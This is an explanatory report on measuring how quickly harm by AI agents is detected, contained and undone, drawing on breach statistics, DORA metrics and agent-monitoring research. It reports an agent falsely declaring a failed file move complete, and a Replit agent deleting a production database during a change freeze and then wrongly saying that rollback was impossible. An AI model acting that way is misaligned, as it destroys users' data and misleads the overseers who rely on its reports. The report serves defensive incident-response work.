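# Measuring how quickly harmful actions by AI agents are detected and undone

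## The stages from a harmful action to a restored system

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person approving each one. Organizations use agents to change databases, send messages, run code and spend money. An agent's deployer is the organization that runs it in its own work or offers it to customers. When an agent does harm, the deployer has to notice, stop the agent and restore what it changed, and each step takes time. The terms for measuring that time come from computer security and the running of large online services, and they fit agents only roughly.

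### How one action reaches a real system

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by cyber agencies from five countries, lists the parts around the LLM as external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows.

The model "never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers. The developer first supplies a list of tools and the input format for each. The model then outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives its input. Ordinary code, usually the deployer's own, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which either makes another call or finishes.

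Suppose a shop has an agent that tidies its customer records. The model emits a tool call to update customer 4071 with a new address. The shop's code passes the request to the database under the agent's credentials, and the database checks that those credentials permit the change and updates the row. At some point in this process, a program writes a log entry. A fault at any of these steps can lengthen an incident.

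The agencies warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, so that an old "allow" stays in force after it should have lapsed. In one of their scenarios, an attacker works through a trusted agent and the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Tools may also act outside the area that the deployer monitors, leaving effects with no useful log entry to match them.

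The agent's own account of its work can be wrong too. In *Remediation*, the software engineer Jack Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It then tried to move the files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them, and declared this stage complete. A timeline based on the agent's reports would have shown no incident, so the times have to come from the systems that the agent changed.

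### Five moments and the intervals between them

At 10:00 the shop's agent begins to write wrong addresses into customer records, 20 a minute. The moment of the first harmful action is the onset. At 10:12 a monitor, a program that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones, raises an alert. This is the first alert, whether or not anyone acts on it, and here nobody does until 10:45. An employee then opens the alert, looks at the records and sees that they are wrong, which is recognition. Recognition can also come from an automatic system that has authority to act. At 10:50 the employee cuts off the agent's access. This is containment, because no further harmful action can occur. By 14:45 staff have restored and checked the records, which completes the rollback.

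| Interval | Starts | Ends | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset to first alert | Onset, 10:00 | First alert, 10:12 | 12 minutes |
| Time to detection | Onset, 10:00 | Recognition, 10:45 | 45 minutes |
| Time to containment | Recognition, 10:45 | Containment, 10:50 | 5 minutes |
| Time to rollback | Recognition, 10:45 | Completed rollback, 14:45 | 4 hours |

Time to containment and time to rollback are both measured from recognition, so they overlap. The whole episode lasts 4 hours 45 minutes, which is time to detection plus time to rollback. The stages correspond loosely to the Detect, Respond, Recover life cycle in *Incident Response*, from NIST, the US standards institute.

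Detection ends at recognition rather than when the monitor fires, because an alert that nobody reads changes nothing. The training company NHIMG, in *How should security teams measure detection latency for AI agent incidents?*, calls it a mistake to treat the time of an alert as the time of detection, and advises teams to timestamp each stage separately. This is a vendor's advice with no supporting data, but the example supports it, since the shop could report 12 minutes or 45 depending on which moment it chose. Real incidents also show long gaps between alert and recognition.

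Research on agents offers some precedent for measuring containment time from the moment a problem is recognized. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a scoring guide for agents that clean up after harm, which grades them on how quickly they act after recognizing the problem. Killing a rogue process, revoking access tokens and freezing an account all count as containment. An agent gets a poor grade if it runs several diagnostic tools while a malicious connection stays open.

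Onset is the hardest of the five moments to determine, because usually nobody sees it happen and staff have to reconstruct it from logs afterwards. Incomplete logs can make detection look faster than it was. If the shop's logs went back only to 10:20, its measured time to detection would be 25 minutes instead of 45. When several agents work together, teams must also decide which action to count as the onset. According to NHIMG, some teams use the first suspicious action by any agent, while others use the first policy violation they can attribute to a particular agent.

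### What "MTTR" can mean

Operations teams usually summarize recovery with the abbreviation MTTR. "MTT" stands for "mean time to", but the "R" has at least four meanings. Atlassian, which sells incident-management software, explains them in its guide *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF*. Each meaning produces a different number for the morning's events at the shop.

Mean time to recovery runs from the failure until everything works again, which is 4 hours 45 minutes here. Mean time to respond ends at the same point but starts at the first alert, so it is 4 hours 33 minutes. Mean time to repair covers only the repair work and its testing, which took 3 hours 55 minutes if staff began as soon as the agent stopped. Mean time to resolve adds the work of preventing a recurrence to the time to recovery. If the shop's engineers spent two more hours on that, it would be 6 hours 45 minutes. The 4-hour time to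 rollback in the table differs from all of these because it starts at recognition.

Atlassian adds that companies most often count time to resolve in business hours, so the total for a repair that runs over to the next morning can leave out 16 hours. This is a poor way to judge the harm from an agent that works through the night, though it may be a fair way to judge a repair team.

Metrics designed for agents have not cleared this up. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery to systems of several cooperating agents. Its formula starts the clock when the system detects a fault, but the paper also counts the detection delay as part of the interval, along with the time taken to choose and carry out a response. The shop's figure is 4 hours by the formula and 4 hours 45 minutes if the detection delay is included.

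Other studies measure much shorter intervals. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's latest step against a set of rules and directs a repair when it finds harm. The check took 7 to 12 seconds on average, depending on the type of agent, and the response took 11 to 26 seconds. Timing starts when a tool call triggers a rule, so it measures the speed of a check that is already directed at the right step. The paper warns against comparing these figures with dwell time, the security industry's term for how long an intruder is present before detection, which often runs to days or months.

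An MTTR figure without a stated start and end is nearly meaningless. Some researchers also dispute whether to average such intervals at all.

### A simple model of the damage

If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the damage is the rate multiplied by the time from onset to containment:

damage = rate of harm × (time to detection + time to containment)

For the shop this is 20 × (45 + 5), or 1,000 wrong records. The agent made 240 of the changes before the alert, 660 between the alert and recognition, and 100 in the five minutes it took to stop it. If someone had acted on the alert immediately and stopped the agent by 10:17, also in five minutes, the total would have been 340, which is 660 fewer. A faster monitor alone could have prevented at most 240 wrong records.

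That comparison assumes the alert was right. A deployer that stops its agent at every alert will also stop it for false ones, and the formula leaves out the downside of those unnecessary stops.

How fast an agent acts matters as much as how long it runs before it is stopped. If the shop had limited its agent to five changes a minute, the same delay by staff would have left 250 wrong records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such limits to interrupt long-running and malicious tasks.

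I would not push the formula much further than this.

 It assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate and ends when the agent stops, and either assumption can fail.

Some actions do all their damage at once. Suppose that at 10:00 the shop's agent had issued a single command that wiped the customer database. Stopping the agent at 10:17 or at 10:50 would not have saved any data. Vanlightly recounts a similar case, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Recovery depended on a working way to undo the deletion, which often doesn't exist. In the coding tests by Xiao and colleagues, many incidents, such as deleted files, allowed no restoration, so for those the researchers looked mainly at whether the system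 could prevent a repeat.

Damage can also spread after the agent has stopped. If staff corrected all the shop's records at 14:45, the average record had been wrong for 4 hours 20 minutes, during which other programs could read it. If the dispatch system sent 150 parcels to wrong addresses in that time, restoring the database would not bring them back. The shop would have to send the goods again. Engineers call this a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that cannot be erased. By a strict definition, the rollback was therefore not complete at 14:45.

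*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves over time, measures recovery as the share of discovered harm that staff have repaired, including everything derived from the original fault. By this measure, the shop had fixed 1,000 of 1,150 items, or 87%. Because the measure includes only discovered harm, a shop that never looked for misdirected parcels would score 100%.

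An agent's long-term memory can also bring the damage back after a restoration. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an old summary in an agent's memory can override fresh evidence. If the shop's agent had stored the wrong addresses as notes, it could write them back into the restored database the next day. The 435 works the survey covers focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve such information than on how to recover from errors in it.

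### Limits agreed in advance

The intervals so far are measured after something has gone wrong, but organizations also set limits beforehand. CMS's *DR Capability Considerations*, a disaster-recovery guide from the US agency that runs Medicare, defines the two main ones. The recovery-time objective is the longest that a system can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the organization's work becomes unacceptable. The recovery-point objective is how far back before the disruption the organization may have to go to find a usable copy of its data. NIST's *RPO* glossary entry defines it as the point in time "to which data must be recovered after an outage". CMS sets a separate limit for verifying the restored data and another, the maximum tolerable downtime, for the whole outage.

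These limits suit a system that stops working. The shop's database kept running normally while the agent filled it with wrong addresses. Suppose the shop tolerates four hours of downtime and took the database offline at 10:50. The outage lasted 3 hours 55 minutes from that point, which is within the limit, but the shop missed the limit by 45 minutes if the count starts at the first wrong record.

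Lost data raises a similar problem. Suppose the shop backs up its database every hour on the half hour. The latest copy, from 10:30, already contains 600 wrong records, so staff have to go back to 09:30. That is 30 minutes before onset, well within a recovery-point objective of one hour. But employees were also entering genuine changes until 10:50, and restoring the whole database to 09:30 would erase 80 minutes of their work. Staff could instead reverse only the agent's changes, but that requires a log with the old value of every record. Slow detection makes this worse because each new backup copies the errors. If the shop keeps backups for a week and takes eight days to notice, it has no clean copy left.

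### Four views on what to improve

Some people think speed of detection matters most, because an agent keeps doing damage while nobody recognizes it as harmful. Others put speed of repair first, because some failures will get past any defence and people live with the consequences until someone reverses them. Advocates of prior approval argue that dangerous actions need a check before they run, because fast detection and repair cannot help when harm is instant and permanent. Critics of the metrics argue that incidents vary so much in length that an average time is misleading.

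## The view that detection speed matters most, and the breach data behind it

The case for putting detection first comes mainly from computer security. An intruder in a company's network can keep copying files and stealing passwords as long as nobody notices. Staff cannot contain or repair a problem they haven't recognized, so a delay in detection delays every later stage. Detection also tends to take longer than containment. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary of an annual IBM study, gives a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 days to contain it. Shortening each by a tenth would save about 18 days in detection and 6 in containment.

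Slow detection can also give attackers time to destroy the backups needed for recovery. Criminals who use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays, increasingly target backups too, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm. In one 2025 attack, a visit to a compromised website infected a single computer. About 70 minutes later a second criminal group had access, and 45 minutes after that its members began exploring the network. If the infection had been caught before they began, only one computer would have needed cleaning. Instead, they went on to steal terabytes of data, destroy the backups and encrypt the servers.

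Another of Mandiant's clients suffered two intrusions in quick succession, which allows an unusually direct comparison. In the first, criminals stole a large volume of customer data and deployed ransomware. During the investigation, someone at the company ran another infected program, and a different gang got in. This time the security team was on alert and removed the intruders within two hours, before they had done much damage. This is a single company, and outside experts were already working on the network when the second gang arrived, so the case can't show how much speed alone reduced the damage.

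### How investigators reconstruct dwell time

Mandiant measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside an organization's systems before being detected. Its investigators work backwards from whatever drew attention, searching login records, file creation times and network logs for the earliest trace they can attribute to the attacker. In the ransomware case, that trace was the browser session on the compromised website. The count ends when the organization learns of the intrusion, whether from its own staff and tools, an outsider's warning or a ransom note.

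The count starts when the intruder enters, so it can include days on which the intruder did nothing harmful. It is therefore at least as long as the time to detection for the same incident.

Missing logs make dwell times look too short, as they do with an agent's time to detection. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average before detection, but Mandiant notes that many organizations keep logs for only 90 days. Detailed recordings of activity on individual computers often go back no more than 30 days. Some attackers also delete login records and falsify the dates on files. The statistics also exclude intrusions that nobody has found, however long they have lasted.

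### Who notices first

Across Mandiant's investigations in 2025, intruders were present for a median of 14 days before being detected, up from 11 the year before. This median, known as dwell time, depends heavily on who first noticed the intrusion.

| Who noticed first | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization itself | 52% | 9 days | 10 days |
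| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days | 11 days |
| The attacker, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 7 days | 5 days |
| All cases | 100% | 14 days | 11 days |

Good internal monitoring probably accounts for some of the 16-day difference. But outsiders' warnings matter most for intrusions that internal tools have missed, so some of the difference may arise because the cases in the second row were harder to detect.

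The attackers' row has the shortest times, but these don't show that the defenders were quick to detect anything. The dwell time ends with a ransom note, which the attackers send once their attack has succeeded. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to tell the victim 44% of the time, after a median of 5 days, while organizations that discovered the attack themselves took a median of 12 days. A company's dwell time can improve just because its attackers worked faster, so anyone who reports a detection time should also report who did the detecting.

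The rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days doesn't show that defenders got worse. Organizations found a larger share of intrusions themselves than in 2024, when it was 43%, and they found them slightly sooner. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the regime. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant encountered, twice the share of the previous year. Over a longer period, the median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023.

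### Why 14 days and 183 days can both be right

IBM's mean of 183 days to identify a breach is 13 times Mandiant's median, but the two numbers describe different incidents. Mandiant counts targeted attacks that its own staff investigated. The IBM study covers 602 organizations that suffered data breaches, including accidental ones, between March 2025 and February 2026. In the previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), human error caused 26% of breaches and IT failures caused 23%. That edition included only breaches that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records.

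The methods also differ. Mandiant's investigators date an intrusion from traces on the machines, while IBM relies on interviews by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, with people who know about their organization's breach. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports 3,558 interviews for the 2026 edition. Interviews can reach organizations that never hired a forensic team, but the accuracy of the dates depends on what the interviewees know.

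A good part of the gap comes from the choice of average. A few very long intrusions raise a mean a lot but barely change a median, which is the middle case. Mandiant doesn't give a mean for all its cases, but its breakdown allows a rough estimate. Organizations detected 41.5% of intrusions within a week and 20.1% within 8 to 30 days. Another 26.7% lasted up to six months, 5.6% up to a year, 5.8% between one and five years, and 0.2% longer still. If each case falls in the middle of its range, and the longest ones lasted just five years, the mean is about 116 days. Even if every case falls at the bottom of its range, the mean is about 45 days. Mandiant's average would therefore be much closer to IBM's if it were calculated the same way.

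Small changes in either series deserve little weight. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the US law firm Baker Donelson, describes the latest rise in the time to identify and contain a breach, from 241 days to 247, as the first in five years. But a six-day rise could easily be chance. IBM recruits different organizations every year, and it warns that its sampling was not scientific and that margins of error can't be calculated from it.

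### What the 200-day cost gap shows

The figure security teams most often show their boards is the extra cost of breaches that last longer. In the 2026 study, breaches that organizations identified and contained in less than 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, and those that took longer cost $5.65 million. The published comparison sorts breaches by duration and averages the cost of each group, with no sign that anyone matched the groups by type, size or industry. It therefore doesn't support SecureWorld's claim that the two groups are the same kind of breach in the same industries, and that the $1.33 million difference is almost entirely due to speed.

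Some kinds of breach are both slower to deal with and more expensive. In IBM's 2025 edition, breaches of data spread over several environments, such as different cloud services and a company's own servers, took 276 days and cost $5.05 million. Breaches of data held only on company premises took 217 days and cost $4.01 million. Attacks through a supplier took 51 days longer than system errors and cost $1.3 million more. The cost gap between fast and slow breaches that year was $1.14 million, about the same as these differences between types. A company with a complicated network could therefore face a long, expensive breach however good its monitoring was.

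The change between the two editions supports the same conclusion. The average cost rose by 12% for fast breaches and 13% for slow ones. The overall average also rose by 12%, to $4.99 million in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). Since fast and slow breaches each rose in cost by about as much as the overall average, the six extra days can't account for much of the increase.

Speed probably saves some money. A longer investigation costs more in staff and consultants, and a thief with more time can take more data. IBM includes investigation costs in its totals, so part of the link between speed and cost is almost automatic. But the comparison combines the time to identify a breach with the time to contain it, so even if all of the $1.33 million came from speed, it would not show how much a company gains by improving detection alone.

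IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) goes further and puts the cost of the average breach at $1,100 per hour. It doesn't explain the calculation, but $4.99 million divided by the hours in 183 days comes to $1,136. If that is the method, the figure doesn't show what an hour's delay costs, because it implies that a breach discovered immediately would cost nothing. The company would still have to pay lawyers and notify customers. Emerging Europe points out that IBM sells the kinds of security product that its findings favour. That is a reason to look closely at how IBM presents the data, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

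### How fast attackers move after entry

Detection that takes days is too slow for many current attacks. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", how long intruders take to get from the first machine to another. Its 2026 average for attackers who use AI was 29 minutes, according to *IBM Data Reveals Economic Ceiling of Traditional Cybersecurity Approaches*.

Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to others, who steal the data or deploy the ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mostly because the first group now installs the second group's software directly instead of looking for a buyer. These cases made up only 9% of Mandiant's investigations. The second group also may not use its access until well after the hand-off; the gang that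 destroyed the backups waited 45 minutes.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the post that announced the findings, contrasts criminals who want immediate impact with spies who want to stay as long as possible. When a spy reads new documents every week, each day cut from detection time protects something. If a gang needs only one afternoon, cutting detection from 14 days to 7 prevents almost no damage, while cutting it from five hours to one could save the company. An average across both groups doesn't show how fast detection must be before improvement starts to matter.

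Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat minor alerts as possible signs of a major attack. It also acknowledges that many teams already have more alerts than they can read, and that some close them in bulk. Acting fast can also disrupt the organization under attack. Some ransomware victims have had to disconnect the system that handles all their employees' logins, which stopped the attack from spreading but also halted their business.

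### From intruders to agents

Harm done by an agent should usually be easier to detect than an intrusion. The agent works under permissions the deployer gave it, and the deployer's own code can record its tool calls, whereas an intruder uses stolen access and often tries to erase the evidence. With good records, the deployer can find an agent's first harmful action by searching a log, which takes much less investigation than measuring an intruder's dwell time.

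Legitimate access can also make harm harder to recognize, because each action looks like normal work. The North Korean IT workers had real accounts and real jobs, and half of the cases took more than four months to come to light. But those workers were hiding who they were, so an employee's honest mistake is a better comparison for most agent failures. In IBM's 2025 edition, organizations took a mean of 162 days to identify breaches caused by insiders' errors, against 194 for malicious insiders. Since both groups had legitimate access but only the malicious insiders had a reason to hide, concealment seems to have added about a month to a delay that was already more than five months long.

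That comparison has limits, because a data breach can be almost invisible. A file left open to the internet works exactly as before, but if an agent deletes a database customers are using, somebody will complain within minutes. The breach figures are most relevant to quiet failures by agents, such as wrong records, leaked data or bad advice, where the log shows successful operations.

Records are also of little use unless someone examines them. In the 2026 study, 46% of organizations secured the "non-human identities" in their AI systems, meaning the accounts and keys that software uses to log in. Baker Donelson reports that 36% of those organizations, or about 17% of the total, monitored how the identities behaved. At the rest, an agent's activity might be logged with nothing in place to flag it.

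The shop's agent from the earlier example wrote 20 wrong addresses a minute. At that rate, it would write 259,200 wrong records in 9 days, the time a typical organization needs to find an intruder on its own. Dwell time is counted in whole days, so an agent incident that began and ended in one morning would count as zero. A deployer has to measure detection time in minutes or seconds, and beating the security industry's median doesn't show that its detection is fast enough.

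A deployer also cannot count on being told about an agent's error. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the attacker revealed the intrusion to collect a ransom, but no ransom demand reveals that an agent has given customers wrong information. If the deployer's monitoring misses the error, discovery depends on customers, who may not know that the answer was wrong. Breach statistics do not measure how long real agent incidents have gone unnoticed.

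### Detection speed instead of rollback rate

Companies whose agents talk to customers have already encountered the argument for detection speed. Some of them treat a low rollback rate as a sign of a successful deployment. (Here, "rollback" means withdrawing an agent from service, not reversing its effects.) Sinch, which sells customer-communication services, questions this measure in its newsletter *The rollback rate is the wrong metric*. Guest editor Gunnar Grosch, a developer advocate at Sinch, argues that a company has to notice a failure before it can withdraw the agent, so a rate of zero may only mean that nobody is looking for failures.

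Grosch's evidence is a Sinch survey in which 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a live customer agent. The share was 81% among those with the most mature guardrails, the controls meant to keep an agent within bounds. If guardrails simply prevented failures, that share should have been lower. Grosch concludes that better-equipped companies see more of their failures, and that companies with no withdrawals probably fail just as often without knowing it.

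The 81% may instead reflect the number of agents each company runs. The question was whether a company had ever withdrawn an agent, and companies with mature controls may run more of them. If every agent has a one-in-five chance of being withdrawn, a company with six agents has a 74% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with eight has an 83% chance. Two extra agents would be enough to produce the whole difference, even if all the companies were equally able to see failures. Sinch also gives no measurement of failures at the companies that reported no withdrawals, so the claim that they fail equally often is a guess.

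Grosch is still right about the measure, because a rollback rate mixes how often agents fail with how often anyone notices, and a company can lower it by monitoring its agents less. He is also right that ordinary monitoring misses many of these failures. It checks whether a system responds, how quickly, and whether it returns an error. An agent can tell a customer about a refund policy that no longer exists while the monitoring software records a successful request. Sinch attributes 17% of the withdrawals to a lack of audit trails, which left teams unable to see what the agent had done. In an informal LinkedIn poll by Sinch, half of those who chose to reply said discovering a failure would take them days or weeks, or would happen only when a customer complained.

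Grosch recommends recording the full input and output of every tool call and testing a sample of live conversations every day. If the daily test reliably catches a certain kind of error, that error should go undetected for about a day at most. An error that affects one in a thousand conversations could go undetected for much longer if the test samples only 1% of them.

But detection speed has the same weakness that Grosch finds in the rollback rate. A company can only time the failures it discovers. One that notices spectacular failures within minutes and misses all the subtle ones will report an excellent average detection time. If it later improves its monitoring and finds a six-month-old error, the average will get worse.

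Deployers can avoid this problem by creating failures whose start time is known. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the executive edition of the study, advises companies to have testers imitate real attackers and to measure how long the security team takes to detect and respond. A deployer can do the same with an agent by planting a harmless imitation of a harmful action, known as a seeded drill. The deployer then knows when the action began and can count an unnoticed drill as a miss instead of leaving it out of the average.

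## Approving actions beforehand or repairing them afterwards

A deployer that notices every harmful action within seconds still has to respond. Much of the evidence on whether to approve actions beforehand or repair them quickly afterwards comes from research on how companies release software, where people have debated the two approaches for over a decade.

### The case for quick repair

On the repair-first view, an organization should make small, easily reversed changes so that each failure is minor and short. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google Cloud programme that studies how teams deliver software. In the foreword to its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim, who worked on some of the early research, writes that companies once dared to release software only once a year. He recalls that in the 2013 research behind DORA, reliability seemed to require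 smaller and much more frequent releases.

Suppose each change to a program has a 2% chance of containing a fault. If a team releases 40 changes together, there is a 55% chance that at least one is faulty, in which case staff have to work out which. If the team releases them one at a time, it should expect just as many faults, but staff will know which change to reverse each time. Small releases can therefore be worthwhile even if they don't prevent any faults.

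The same reasoning applies to an agent's work. The shop in the earlier examples could let its agent correct 50 customer records at a time, rather than 5,000, and save the old values. Someone could then check each group and undo the changes if necessary.

### What DORA measures

Three of DORA's measures concern failure and repair. A deployment is the installation of a new version of software for its users. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a reversal or an urgent fix. Failed deployment recovery time is how long it takes to recover from such a deployment. The rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in the live system. Two other measures cover speed: how often a team deploys, and how long a finished change takes to reach users.

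The latest figures come from DORA's survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA is not running a survey in 2026, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026), so there will be no newer figures this year.

| Failed deployment recovery time | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than one hour | 21.3% |
| One hour to one day | 35.3% |
| One day to one week | 28% |
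| One week to one month | 9.4% |
| One to six months | 4.9% |
| More than six months | 1% |

| Rate | Respondents with this change failure rate | Respondents with this rework rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| 4–8% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 8–16% | 26% | 26.1% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| 32–64% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% | 7.3% |

The median respondent's team has trouble with 8% to 16% of its changes and takes between an hour and a day to recover. A deployer that plans to repair its agent's mistakes within an hour is assuming a recovery speed that about one in five software teams reports.

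These are people's estimates of what "generally" happens, not measurements from logs. As with many MTTR figures, the survey question also doesn't define when recovery time starts, so the recovery times can include an unknown amount of detection time.

In 2024 DORA moved recovery time from its stability measures to its speed measures. RedMonk (2025) explains that the change failure rate had never fitted well statistically with the other measures, so DORA regrouped them and added the rework rate alongside the change failure rate. Grouping recovery with speed makes sense because a repair is a release, and a team that can release quickly can also fix quickly. But it also means that a team's recovery time is a poor guide to how often it fails, so a deployer needs to measure both.

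### AI-assisted development and unstable releases

In DORA's 2024 research, each 25% increase in AI adoption went with an estimated 1.5% fall in the speed and volume of software delivery and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, greater AI adoption went with faster, higher-volume delivery, but still with more instability. One possible reason for the instability is that AI produces larger batches of code, which are harder to review.

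The 2025 effects are modest. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the team measures them in standard deviations, which show how far heavier users of AI differ from the average respondent. They can't be converted into hours or dollars. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that AI had a larger effect on individual effectiveness than on instability, and infers that developers gain more time than they lose to unstable software. That doesn't follow, because the two effects are on different scales.

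DORA tested a version of the idea that AI could make instability matter less by helping teams fix problems so fast that users hardly notice. It found no sign that unstable releases did less damage to heavy users of AI. Instability still went with worse products and more burnout. This counts against the hope that AI by itself will make failures less harmful. It doesn't show that fast recovery is useless, because DORA compared levels of AI use, not fast and slow recovery.

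The results on reversal give more support to the repair-first view. Teams that often used version control to undo changes got a bigger improvement in team performance from AI. DORA says this did not make their releases more stable, but suspects that being able to undo changes quickly helps teams cope with the instability. Teams that worked in small batches also saw a larger improvement in their products from AI, though individuals reported a slightly smaller gain in their own effectiveness.

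DORA goes too far when it calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". It sorted survey respondents into seven groups, and the two that combined above-average speed with low instability made up 40% of the sample, which shows that a team can have both. But another 15% were in a group with stable systems and a slower pace, so teams can also be stable without releasing often. Because the survey covers a single point in time, it can't show whether frequent releases made the fast teams stable or whether stable systems let them release often.

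More recent figures come from companies that sell tools to software teams. Faros, using two years of data from 22,000 developers, reports a 242.7% rise in live incidents per pull request (a proposed change to code). *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that in August 2026 automated builds were failing less often than earlier in the year and developers were fixing broken ones sooner. These findings can both be true because CircleCI measures tests that run before release, while Faros counts problems that reached users. The Faros figure is more relevant to harm that gets through, although such a ratio can also rise because a company has started recording its incidents more carefully.

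### Releasing a change in stages

In a canary release, engineers give a new version to a few users first, which can limit the damage if the version is bad. Suppose the shop wants to install a new version of its second agent, which handles 2,000 customer conversations an hour.

1. The shop's software sends a random 5% of conversations, about 100 an hour, to the new version.
2. It picks another random 5%, still handled by the old version, as a control group.
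3. A program counts failures in both groups, such as conversations that end in a complaint.
4. If the new version has at least five more failures than the control group within an hour, the program sends every conversation back to the old version.
5. Otherwise the shop raises the share to 25%, repeats the comparison, and eventually moves everyone over.

Suppose the old version fails in 2% of conversations and the new one in 10%. The first hour should produce about 10 failures in the trial group and 2 in the control group, and the rule would catch the bad version about 86% of the time. If the new version were as good as the old one, the rule would reverse it by mistake about 1% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more bad versions but also reverse more good ones. The control group keeps the program from reversing the new version because of unrelated problems. If the payment system broke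 down, for example, complaints would rise in both groups.

In a full release, with all 2,000 conversations going to the new version, the first 10 failures would occur within three minutes instead of an hour. But if staff then needed half an hour to reverse the release, another 100 conversations would fail, compared with 5 in the trial. The small share mainly protects users while a person or program is still responding.

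This machinery has to keep up with the number of changes. At Spotify, AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of code changes that developers merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. If the share of faulty changes stays the same, twice as many changes means twice as many rollbacks, and a team that could handle them one at a time may develop a backlog.

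Some agents also rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools, and each rewrite is in effect a new release. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes freezing each update and testing it on fresh examples. Before a limited canary release, the update would have to improve on the current version in at least one respect, not fall too far behind an approved reference version in others, and pass fixed checks, such as limits on permissions. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a real agent. Lonkar also acknowledges the method's main weakness, which is that rollback "restores configuration but cannot reverse irreversible external actions." If the shop's new agent promises 10 customers refunds they aren't due, bringing back the old version doesn't withdraw the promises.

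### The case for checking first

One coding agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, too quickly for any monitor that alerts a person to have stopped it. Such cases motivate the view that actions should be checked before they run. Obsidian Security's *Stop Destructive and Irreversible Agent Actions* (2026) argues that an agent can list its tools, choose a destructive one and use it within a second, while alerts depend on an analyst having minutes to investigate. Obsidian sells software that blocks agent actions, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound.

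Under its test, a deployer should check an action before it runs if recovery would involve restoring a backup, calling lawyers or telling the public. Detection is enough for actions that someone can just undo.

Obsidian's next step is less convincing. It recommends fixed automatic rules for irreversible actions, human approval for actions that are reversible but consequential, and logging for the rest. This keeps people out of the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. Its reason is speed, but an action waiting for approval hasn't happened yet, so a database is in no danger while a person takes ten minutes to decide whether to delete it. Speed is therefore a weak argument against asking first, though it is a good one against relying on alerts after the event. Obsidian also applies its rule inconsistently, since it lists submitting a purchase order as irreversible but recommends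 human approval for large purchase orders, which seems right.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a fuller way to sort actions, based on how serious a failure could be, how easily someone could reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do. The report was published by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together universities, AI companies and civil society groups, and its authors come from all three. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer control than one that follows a fixed procedure. The report counts payments, deletions, overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible. Since no single control will catch everything, it recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

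Stakes and reversibility already separate most of what the shop's agents do:

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Drafting a product description: log it | Emailing one customer a delivery reminder: automatic check |
| **High stakes** | Changing every price in the catalog: automatic check and close monitoring | Deleting the customer database: human approval |

Broad categories of action can mislead, though. Partnership on AI would class the agent's wrong address changes as irreversible because they overwrote data, but the shop can restore the old addresses if it kept a copy. A category like "deletion" also groups deleting a temporary file with deleting the customer database. The deployer has to sort actions by their effects in its own systems and by which ways of undoing them it has tested.

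### Checking each tool call automatically

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an automatic check that sits between an agent and its tools and intercepts each tool call before it runs. The check first extracts all the text in the call, including text deep in nested data. It then compares that text with 22 patterns of dangerous content, such as database commands slipped into an ordinary request. Finally, it applies the deployer's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

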